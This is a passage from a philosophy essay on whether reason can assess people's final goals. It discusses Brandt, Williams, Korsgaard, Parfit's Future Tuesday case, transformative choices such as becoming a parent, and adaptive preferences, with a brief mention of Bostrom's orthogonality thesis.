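Brandt can't easily exclude facts about digestion, because he counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wants. Limiting the test to facts that bear on whether eating in company is worth wanting would require a view about what makes it worth wanting, and his procedure was supposed to work without one. Vividness causes a similar difficulty. David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on whether she encounters them in words or pictures, and the facts don't determine which presentation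 is right.

A terrible desire might also survive Brandt's test. A sadist who concentrated on his victims' pain might come to enjoy it more, and his desire would then be rational by Brandt's definition. Passing the test would show that his goal doesn't depend on ignorance or inattention, but not that it is worth having.

### Reasoning from what a person already wants

Bernard Williams used deliberation as the test, where Brandt had used exposure to facts. In his 1980 paper *Internal and External Reasons*, the source of the bottle of petrol example, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if deliberating soundly from her existing motives could motivate her to do it. He counted loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as motives, as well as desires.

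He also used "deliberation" to cover more than finding means to an end. It includes deciding which of two projects matters more, fitting both into a week, and working out what would make an evening entertaining. It also includes imagining what it would be like to get what one wants, which can create or destroy a desire. A person can therefore gain or lose a final goal by deliberating, but only if the deliberation starts from something she already cares about.

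Williams took an example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams says the family's claim is false if no sound deliberation from Owen's own motives would lead him to enlist. He later gave the harsher example of a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that deliberation could turn into a wish to stop. Williams is willing to call the man cruel, but denies that he has a reason to treat her better.

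Whether this procedure assesses goals depends on what counts as sound deliberation. Williams thought it should correct factual mistakes, because anyone who deliberates has an interest in getting the facts right, which is itself a modest value. He refused to assume that everyone who deliberates also has an interest in morality or in their own future.

Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams's argument doesn't show that the cruel husband lacks a reason to treat his wife better. If some principle of reasoning would lead anyone to care about other people, whatever their initial motives, then the husband could reach that conclusion by sound deliberation. One can doubt that such a principle exists, but Williams can't rule it out just by requiring that deliberation start from a person's existing motives.

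Michael Smith thinks reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he says that a person has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. Smith's theory concerns what this fully rational self would advise, not what she would do in the person's place. For example, a squash player who has just lost badly feels like hitting his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk across and shake hands. But as he is, he would lose control if he walked across, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court.

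Smith also claims that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. His evidence is that moral arguments have sometimes produced agreement. This is rather weak support, since the people who came to agree may have had similar sympathies from the start.

Coherence alone won't make people's goals converge. The woman who wants her neighbours to flourish and the woman who wants them to suffer both satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, and however one unifies her desires, the other can unify hers around the opposite aim. More facts needn't help, because the two women may already know the same things about their neighbours. Convergence therefore requires something else that favours one aim over the other. In later work, Smith argued that an ideal agent must want to help people exercise their capacity to reason and must not want to interfere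 with it. If so, fully rational people would share a goal because Smith's idea of an ideal agent includes it.

Nick Bostrom, by contrast, proposed in 2012 that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than people could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the argument from this thesis to the danger of such machines relies on two different senses of "intelligence". In their view, skill in reaching given goals may be compatible with any goal, but general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom can answer that a machine might reflect on its goal and keep it. Müller and Cannon's objection works only if reflection counts against some goals, which Humeans deny.

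### Do means need a worthy end?

The procedural tests are compatible with the Humean view that reason can assess means but not final goals. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that this view is unstable, because nobody can be required to take the means to her ends unless there are also ends she is required to have.

Her argument, as Hubin sets it out, begins with how we tell what a person's ends are. If a person's ends are whatever she actually pursues, she can never fail to pursue them. Nobody could then break a rule that told people to pursue their ends, so the rule couldn't guide them. Hubin compares this to the king in *The Little Prince*, who claims to rule the stars but commands the sun to set at twenty to eight, when the almanac says it will.

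The Humean therefore has to separate a person's ends from what she pursues. He could say that her ends are what she has reason to want, but then reason would be judging ends. He could say instead that they are what she really wants, rather than what tempts her now. But then he must claim that she ought to pursue what she really wants. Korsgaard points out that this claim isn't about means, so the Humean has gone beyond instrumental rationality.

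Hubin thinks that the worry underneath this argument comes from combining three claims:

- An action has the support of reason only because it serves the person's ends.
- An end can't give her a reason to act unless there is a reason for the end.
- Reason can't assess her final ends in themselves.

Anyone who accepts all three claims must conclude that nobody ever has a reason to do anything. Korsgaard rejects the third claim, while Hubin rejects the second, drawing on a theory of law.

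A court order may get its validity from a statute, and the statute from a constitution, but this chain must end somewhere. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the most basic rule of a legal system is neither valid nor invalid. People accept it, and calling any other law "valid" means that the law meets this rule's conditions. In the same way, it made no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long. Hubin likewise treats a person's final ends as brute facts about her that are neither rational nor irrational. What makes an action rational for her is that it stands in the right relation to those facts.

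This removes the contradiction, but it makes "rational" weaker praise. A law can be valid in Hart's sense and still be so wicked that people should disobey it. Hubin says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them. Calling an action rational describes how it looks from the person's own point of view and leaves open whether anyone should do it.

Warren Quinn, who devised the self-torturer, doubted that facts about a person's psychology could give her even this kind of reason. He imagined having an urge to turn on any radio he saw was off, but not to hear anything. He couldn't see how the urge gave him a reason to turn any of them on. Hubin agrees, but says that an urge isn't a value, since people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing sleep there. This answers the radio example, but a critic can still ask why valuing something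 should give a person a reason when an urge doesn't. Hubin then has to fall back on Hart's answer that the chain simply stops.

James Dreier defends the Humean with a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles offers him a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts that as well and still refuses the conclusion. His problem is that he won't draw inferences, and adding premises can't fix that.

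Suppose someone has a goal, knows what it requires and does nothing. We could give her the further goal of doing what instrumental rationality demands, but she would do nothing about that goal either. Dreier concludes that taking the means can't be just another of a person's goals, because without some tendency to do it she couldn't respond to reasons at all. This explains well why the requirement seems special. He also claims that all ultimate reasons are instrumental, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't follow. A person may need the ability to connect ends with means before she can have any reasons, but this doesn't show what she has reason to do.

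Stephen Finlay gives a more drastic reply in *Against All Reason?*. He thinks that a genuine rule of reason about means must be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also break. He examines several ways of stating the rule, including Korsgaard's, and finds none that meets both conditions. He therefore suggests that there is no such rule, and that a person's desires explain why they need to take particular means. If he is right, the authority whose source Korsgaard asks for doesn't exist.

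Korsgaard holds that to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, as if giving oneself a law, and that this involves seeing the end as in some way good. The encyclopedia entry draws an objection from Wallace (2001), who discusses this account in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*. People can pursue an end in which they see nothing good, as the man who decided on an affair against his better judgement may have done, and the requirement to take the means seems to apply to them too. Even if Korsgaard had shown that some ends are required, she would need another argument to establish which ones.

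### Agony on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit tried to refute the Humean with an example in *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad and that it will happen to him. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational, although it doesn't rest on any false belief. If he is right, Hume was wrong to think that reason can't criticize our goals themselves.

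*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on Richard Chappell's philosophy blog, sets out a reply by Sharon Street, who holds that what is valuable for someone depends on that person's own attitudes. Street points out that we can imagine the man in two ways. In the first, he is indifferent only beforehand, and his attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he does all he can to escape it. A Humean can explain what is wrong here without judging any goal in itself, because the man might pay 100 on Monday to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and then pay far more on Tuesday morning to move it back.

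Perhaps instead he is also indifferent to the pain on Tuesdays, while he feels it. Street, who calls this man Indy, asks us to imagine him in detail. He may be like a Buddhist monk who keeps calm on hot coals, feeling pain but not suffering from it as other people would. If so, it isn't so strange for him to schedule painful things for Tuesdays.

Chappell answers that Street has changed the pain as well as the date. If Indy were in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference could be a sensible response to how the pain feels. To test indifference to Tuesdays, we need a man whose mind works the same way every day and who discounts the pain only because of the date. Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

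- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering, and makes him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't distance himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the first session, but then he no longer seems reasonable. Choosing the second would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

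This repairs Parfit's example, but the verdict still depends on how the choice strikes us. A Humean can say that the man is very unlike us and will suffer badly on Tuesday, but that he makes no mistake. None of the procedures is sure to show that he is irrational. He would fail Brandt's test if vividly imagining the pain made him care about it, but pass if it left him unmoved. He resembles Maurice's neighbour, who disliked staying at home whenever the alternative began with the letter M. To call either of them irrational, we have to say that some differences aren't worth caring about.

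Parfit, a realist about reasons, was willing to say so. He believed in facts about what people have reason to want that don't depend on what they do want. Humeans find such facts mysterious, but Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that a fact about what someone ought to believe given her evidence seems no less mysterious. A Humean could reply that following the evidence is only a means to true beliefs. That reply doesn't easily account for the woman who overheard the score of the match she had recorded, since her evidence supported a belief that served none of her goals.

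Korsgaard uses Carroll's tortoise against realists as well. If it is a fact that the man ought to care about Tuesdays, he can still ask why he should apply that fact to his choices. If the answer is a further fact, that he ought to apply the first one, he can ask the same question again. Realists answer that anyone who asks why he should do what he ought to do hasn't understood the word "ought". That seems fair as a point about the word, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that there are facts about what we ought to do.

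Even if Parfit is right about the man, his example supports only a limited conclusion, because agony is about as clear a case of something bad as there is. Realists would need much more to tell the woman who couldn't rank law and music which one to want.

### Testing one goal against the others

Robert Nozick looked for smaller steps beyond Hume. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he started with the usual axioms of consistent preference and added further conditions. One is that a rational person shouldn't have preferences that, all things considered, she would rather not have, such as an addict's unwanted craving. Another is that, unless she has a particular reason not to, she should want to keep whatever she needs to have and act on preferences at all, such as her life and her ability to think.

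Most Humeans could accept these conditions. One compares two of a person's own attitudes, and the other picks out things that are useful for almost any goal. They exclude some preferences that the axioms allow, but the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays and the woman who wants her neighbours to suffer can both satisfy them if they are content to be that way. It also isn't obvious that a person should side with the higher attitude when the two conflict. A man whose parents taught him that music was frivolous may wish that he didn't love it, and he might do better to give up the wish.

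Nozick's condition compares a preference with what the person thinks of it. A broader approach is to assess each goal in the light of all the others. Hubin's last story about Amelia shows how this can work. Suppose her goals have the following values for her, and that values add up:

| Goal | Value to Amelia | Chance if she keeps wanting a healthy relationship | Chance if she stops wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|
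| A healthy relationship with her mother | 50 | 2% | 0% |
| Finishing her degree | 30 | 20% | 80% |
| Close friendships | 20 | 30% | 90% |

If she keeps the goal, she can expect 1 + 6 + 6 = 13. If she could get rid of it, she could expect 0 + 24 + 18 = 42. By her own present values, she would be better off without the goal she values most, and she can work this out without being told what is worth wanting. She could go on to examine the degree in the same way. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, one plank at a time. In principle, a person could replace all her goals this way, as long as she never examined all of them at once.

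Amelia judges her degree partly by her friendships and her friendships partly by her degree. She never uses a goal to justify itself, and each check can come out against the goal she is checking, so in that sense her reasoning isn't circular.

Someone who assesses her goals by her other goals may still reach conclusions that depend on which goals she starts with. A lawyer might want to become a partner in her firm and also to spend her evenings with her child, but be unable to do both. If she takes either goal as given, she should give up the other. She can choose by asking which she wants more, but then her choice depends on the strength of her desires, which she hasn't assessed. She could try to assess it by her remaining goals, but she hasn't assessed how strongly she should want those either.

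The woman who wants her neighbours to suffer can also use the method. She may discover that insulting them in the street makes them wary and spoils her more ambitious schemes, and so decide to stop. Her goals would then fit together better, and by her own standards she would have improved them, without having to ask whether she should want her neighbours to do well instead.

Beliefs support one another in a similar way, but observations, which people can't choose, may overturn all of them. Experience might overturn goals in the same way. Someone who has wanted to be a musician since childhood may try it for a year and find that it bores her. In the 1990s, Elijah Millgram argued that people learn what matters to them from experiences like this, treating pleasure and displeasure roughly as they treat observations.

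If so, the woman with two job offers could learn something about the goal of a good career by having one for a while. But she would have to interpret what she felt. A novelist who is miserable at her desk every morning may be right to carry on, because the book is worth the misery. And the woman who wants her neighbours to suffer may enjoy their suffering as much as she expected.

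## What if a choice changes the goals it will be judged by?

A year at the start-up might teach the woman with two job offers what she wants from a career, but it might also change what she wants. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and a conservation job with her local council. Police work would give her very little autonomy, which she would find frustrating given her present values. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, so she would probably come to care more about conformity. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

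The usual example is becoming a parent. Pettigrew, who has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, noticed that some of his friends came to value time with a new child above time with friends, though they liked their friends as much as ever. Suppose a woman deciding whether to have a child expects a change like this:

| | Her present scale | Her scale if she becomes a parent |
|---|---|---|
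| Has a child | 40 | 90 |
| Stays childless | 60 | 20 |

If she stays childless, she will keep her present scale.

Comparing the expected utilities of different options makes sense only if all the numbers come from one scale. This woman has two scales. She should stay childless according to the first and have a child according to the second. Whichever she does, she will think afterwards that she chose well.

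Pettigrew also describes a case in which someone will regret whichever choice she makes. If Cheragh writes the novel she has been planning, her literary standards will rise and the book will fall short of them, so she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

Not every change of taste causes this trouble. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If his goal is to enjoy himself, that goal stays the same and only the means change, so he should keep his £50. Fernando's scheme lets him bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this but knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He doesn't want to give to charity for pleasure, so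 we can't treat the change as a change in what he enjoys. It also seems much less obvious than in Erik's case that his later preference should determine what he chooses now.

### Can she know what a child will be worth to her?

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the woman can't even fill in her table. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, as guides for prospective parents recommend. She compares this person to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows everything science can teach her about colour. According to Paul, Mary can't know what seeing red is like until she leaves the room, so she can't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul thinks someone who has never had a child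 is in the same position.

Paul calls an experience like this epistemically transformative, because it teaches people something they can't learn any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, uses "transformative" for experiences that are both.

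If the woman can't know what a child will be worth to her, any number she writes down is a guess. Even if the guess turns out to be right, Paul denies that it was rational to rely on it. A cautious rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst outcome, doesn't help, because she would still need to know how bad the worst outcome is. The argument applies equally to staying childless because of what having a child would be like. It doesn't apply to someone who has a child for another reason, such as needing an heir or help on the farm.

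One reply is that she can ask other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* reports an example from Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa. Everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it is rational to look without knowing what the experience will be like.

Parents don't all agree, but expected utility theory can account for that. Suppose reports from people like her suggest an 80 percent chance that, as a parent, she would value having a child at 100, and a 20 percent chance that she would value it at 50. Her estimate is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, the figure in the table.

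Paul answers that the evidence is poor. Many studies had found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average, others gave mixed results, and researchers couldn't yet say which individuals would do well. She also objects that anyone who chose by statistics would have to ignore her own feelings. Paul finds it bizarre that Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable, would have to have one if most parents turned out to be better off.

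The philosopher Sarah Moss adds that a general percentage is useful only to someone who knows she isn't unusual. Suppose half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of describing birth that way is 50 percent.

These difficulties are real, but they don't defeat the reply. Decision theorists ask for reasonable probabilities rather than knowledge, and a woman with poor evidence can use a wide range of estimates. Anne needn't ignore her feelings either, since she can ask how things went for parents who had expected to be miserable. But she can't learn from other people's reports which scale to use. Parents judge parenthood by the goals they acquired after having children, so even perfect reports would only fill in the table's second column.

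Paul proposes in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that the woman instead ask whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become. If she has that desire, she has it now, so she can act on it without knowing what she will find.

But people can also make discoveries by going to war, and few would go for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that someone who has a child out of curiosity shows too little concern for the child, and that curiosity doesn't help anyone choose between two new lives. *Choosing to be changed* also objects to making discovery the only basis for such a choice. If the woman has to decide which discoveries are worth making, she needs a scale of value again.

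### Decisions with no way back

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had studied these choices since the 1980s. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. When someone offers a bowl of identical sweets, people just pick one, because they have no reason to prefer any of them. At the other extreme they "opt". Opting has four features:

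- The choice is likely to transform the person's central beliefs and desires.
- She can't go back, or only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows both of these things when she chooses.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may measure the success of her life against it.

Ullmann-Margalit suggests Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved as a possible example. Someone who changes her life but feels she has no alternative is converting, not opting. Someone who changes it through many small decisions, without noticing that they add up to a big one, is drifting.

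Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires that guide a person's choices a "rationality base." Opting replaces this base with one the person can't foresee, and the person must choose between the two using the current one. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the ordinary idea of the best choice doesn't cover opting, though people may still be able to opt reasonably.

One reasonable strategy is to split the big decision into several small ones that she can reverse. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* recommends similar steps, such as finding housing before emigrating. But some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried first. Even where small steps are possible, each may change her goals slightly and make the next one look attractive.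 She could end up with a life she would have refused at the start and, unlike the self-torturer, might not regret it.

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang denies that choices like these raise any difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice. A story in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) makes it look too simple to apply the standard theory by using the woman's present scale for everything, including the person she might become. In the story, a man hesitates to have children because he doesn't want to become as boring as his friends did when they had theirs. He has a child, becomes just as boring, and is happy. He chose badly by his old scale but well by his new one, and Ullmann-Margalit asks on whose behalf anyone could say whether he chose well.

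### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew's solution is to count all the scales. He treats a person as a series of selves at different times, each with its own utilities. According to Pettigrew, she should use her present probabilities, together with a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves:

U(o) = w₁ · u₁(o) + w₂ · u₂(o) + w₃ · u₃(o)

Here o is an outcome, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of her past, present and future selves. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. For each outcome, the future self is the one she would become if that outcome happened. Suppose that the woman was even less keen on children when she was younger:

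| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Stays childless | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The result depends on the weights:

| Weights for past, present and future | Has a child | Stays childless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 2 + 28 + 18 = 48 | 7 + 42 + 12 = 61 |
| 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 2 + 12 + 54 = 68 | 7 + 18 + 36 = 61 |

With the first weights she should stay childless, and with the second she should have a child. If her past self's weight stays at 0.1, the result changes when her future self's weight passes 0.46.

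The numbers must also be comparable between selves, which is the problem Ann and Ben had when adding up their utilities for a holiday. If we halve every number on the parent's scale, her preferences stay the same, but the 90 becomes 45. With the second set of weights, having a child then scores only 41, and she should stay childless after all. Pettigrew proposes matching gaps on one self's scale with gaps on another's. For example, we might assume that relief from a toothache is worth the same to her before and after she has a child. That is plausible for toothache, but her preferences alone can't confirm it.

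Even if the numbers are comparable, she needs a reason for the weights. She could give every year of her life equal weight. If she is thirty and expects to live to eighty, most of the weight goes to her future selves, which favours having a child. But this also gives weight to goals she has abandoned. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost that desire and now wants to study physics. If a band and a university both make her an offer, it is hard to see why her old ambition should count against physics, however long she had it.

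Another idea is to give more weight to selves that resemble her present one. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think that he has ceased to exist if that happens. On this approach, the more parenthood would change the woman, the less her future self counts, so she should probably stay childless. But the approach would also require an alcoholic deciding whether to get treatment to discount his sober self, which seems wrong.

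Paul objects that Pettigrew treats future selves like other people, even though the woman is deciding about a life she will live herself. Setting the weights is also a problem. If she sets them by what she cares about today, her present goals still decide the matter. If she must set them another way, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on her present goals, which a Humean will say she can't have.

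### Acting for a value not yet grasped

In a 2018 book, the philosopher Agnes Callard denies that people usually leap from one set of goals to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that even the decision to have a child is "embedded in a longer transformative journey", since prospective parents often spend a long time thinking and learning about parenthood. She calls this kind of gradual change aspiration.

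Suppose someone takes a wine-tasting course because she suspects that wine has something to offer that she can't yet taste. She can't say what it is, so she can't give her real reason for taking the course. Callard thinks she has a "proleptic" reason, a provisional one based on a dim idea of a value she hopes to understand better. She can therefore act rationally before she knows what success will be like.

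A sceptic can say this is just the ordinary pursuit of a second-order desire, a desire to have some other desire. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about fun. He is sure that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires, would change him. He already wants to become more like Gail, and seeing more of her is a means to that goal. The wine student may likewise want to become someone who loves wine.

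A defender of Callard can object that the student would feel cheated by a drug that made her crave wine. The drug would give her the desire she wanted to have, but she also wanted to taste what is good in wine. The sceptic can then describe her desire more carefully, as a desire to love wine for qualities she has learned to notice. That desire is enough to make taking the course instrumentally rational.

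Callard's account still adds that the student can fail by her first idea of the goal while improving that idea. She may begin the course thinking that knowing about wine means recognising expensive bottles, and learn that it has little to do with price. She specifies her goal much as the woman with two job offers specified what a good career was, but she has to taste a lot of wine first.

She also has to hope there is something to learn. A new member of a cult may have a dim sense of some value and expect to understand it later. If she says after a year that she understands it, we can't tell from that whether the cult has taught her something or indoctrinated her.

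### The fox and the pill

People can also become more successful by wanting less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants them, so he no longer has an unsatisfied desire. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is available.

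Suppose a woman has ten goals and has reached four of them. If she stops caring about the other six, she has reached all her goals, although nothing else in her life has changed. A pill that made people content with anything would also leave everyone who took it with all their goals met.

If success means having satisfied goals, the fox and the pill-taker seem to have succeeded. This standard measures only how well a person's goals fit the world, and she can improve the fit by changing either the world or her goals. Similarly, the swimmer who intended to race but not to register could become coherent by giving up the race.

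A woman who is offered the pill still has to decide with her present goals, so it doesn't follow that she should take it. If she wants to design heart monitors, the pill won't help her do that. By her present scale it is a good choice only if she values contentment very highly. The pill looks better if we count the goals it would give her, as Pettigrew's method can. Suppose taking it is worth 0 to her past self, 10 to her present self and 100 to the self it would produce. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 it scores 63, more than the 61 the childless woman scored for going on as she was. Pettigrew could give that future self less weight, but he would need a reason that doesn't also apply to parents.

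Pettigrew discusses a similar worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. But if the nudge leads to an experience that changes their values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change.

We could avoid these problems by always judging success by the original goals. The fox would then fail, because he wanted grapes and didn't get any, but so would a runner who loses a leg, gives up racing after two miserable years and comes to love coaching. *Transformative experiences* gives the example of sudden poverty, which may give someone preferences that are rational in her new situation, even though it would have been better if she had never become poor. The original goals may also have been adaptive. If a girl grows up expecting little and becomes ambitious at university,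 it would be odd to judge her later life by what she wanted before she went.

Elster looked instead at how preferences arise. The fox stops wanting the grapes without noticing why, and he would probably want them again if the branch dropped. Elster contrasted this with deliberately planning one's own character, as when a Buddhist trains herself to want less. But someone who knowingly takes the pill has also planned her character. To exclude her, we have to add that new goals should respond to the things they aim at. The pill-taker would be just as content with prison as with music, so her contentment isn't a response to either.

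| Change | Judged by the original goals | Judged by how the new goals arose |
|---|---|---|
| The fox stops wanting the grapes | Failure | Bad, because he has learned nothing about the grapes |
| A musician gives up after a year of boredom | Failure | Good, because she has learned what the life is like |
| The injured runner comes to love coaching | Failure | Good, because she has found out what coaching offers |
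| Someone takes the pill | Failure, unless she wanted contentment most | Bad, because she would be content with anything |
| A reluctant woman becomes a devoted parent | Failure | Mixed |

The parent is hard to classify. She gets to know her child and so learns what the child is worth, but she also goes through large hormonal changes, which act more like the pill. Even a goal with a good history may not be a good goal, just as passing Brandt's test didn't make the sadist's desire a good one.

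Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows another limit. She has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. In three months the virus will be gone, and she could have a different child without that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably come to love the child so much that she wouldn't exchange that child for any other. Her love would be a response to a real person, and there would be nothing wrong with how it arose. She should still wait, even though she can foresee that she would be glad she hadn't.
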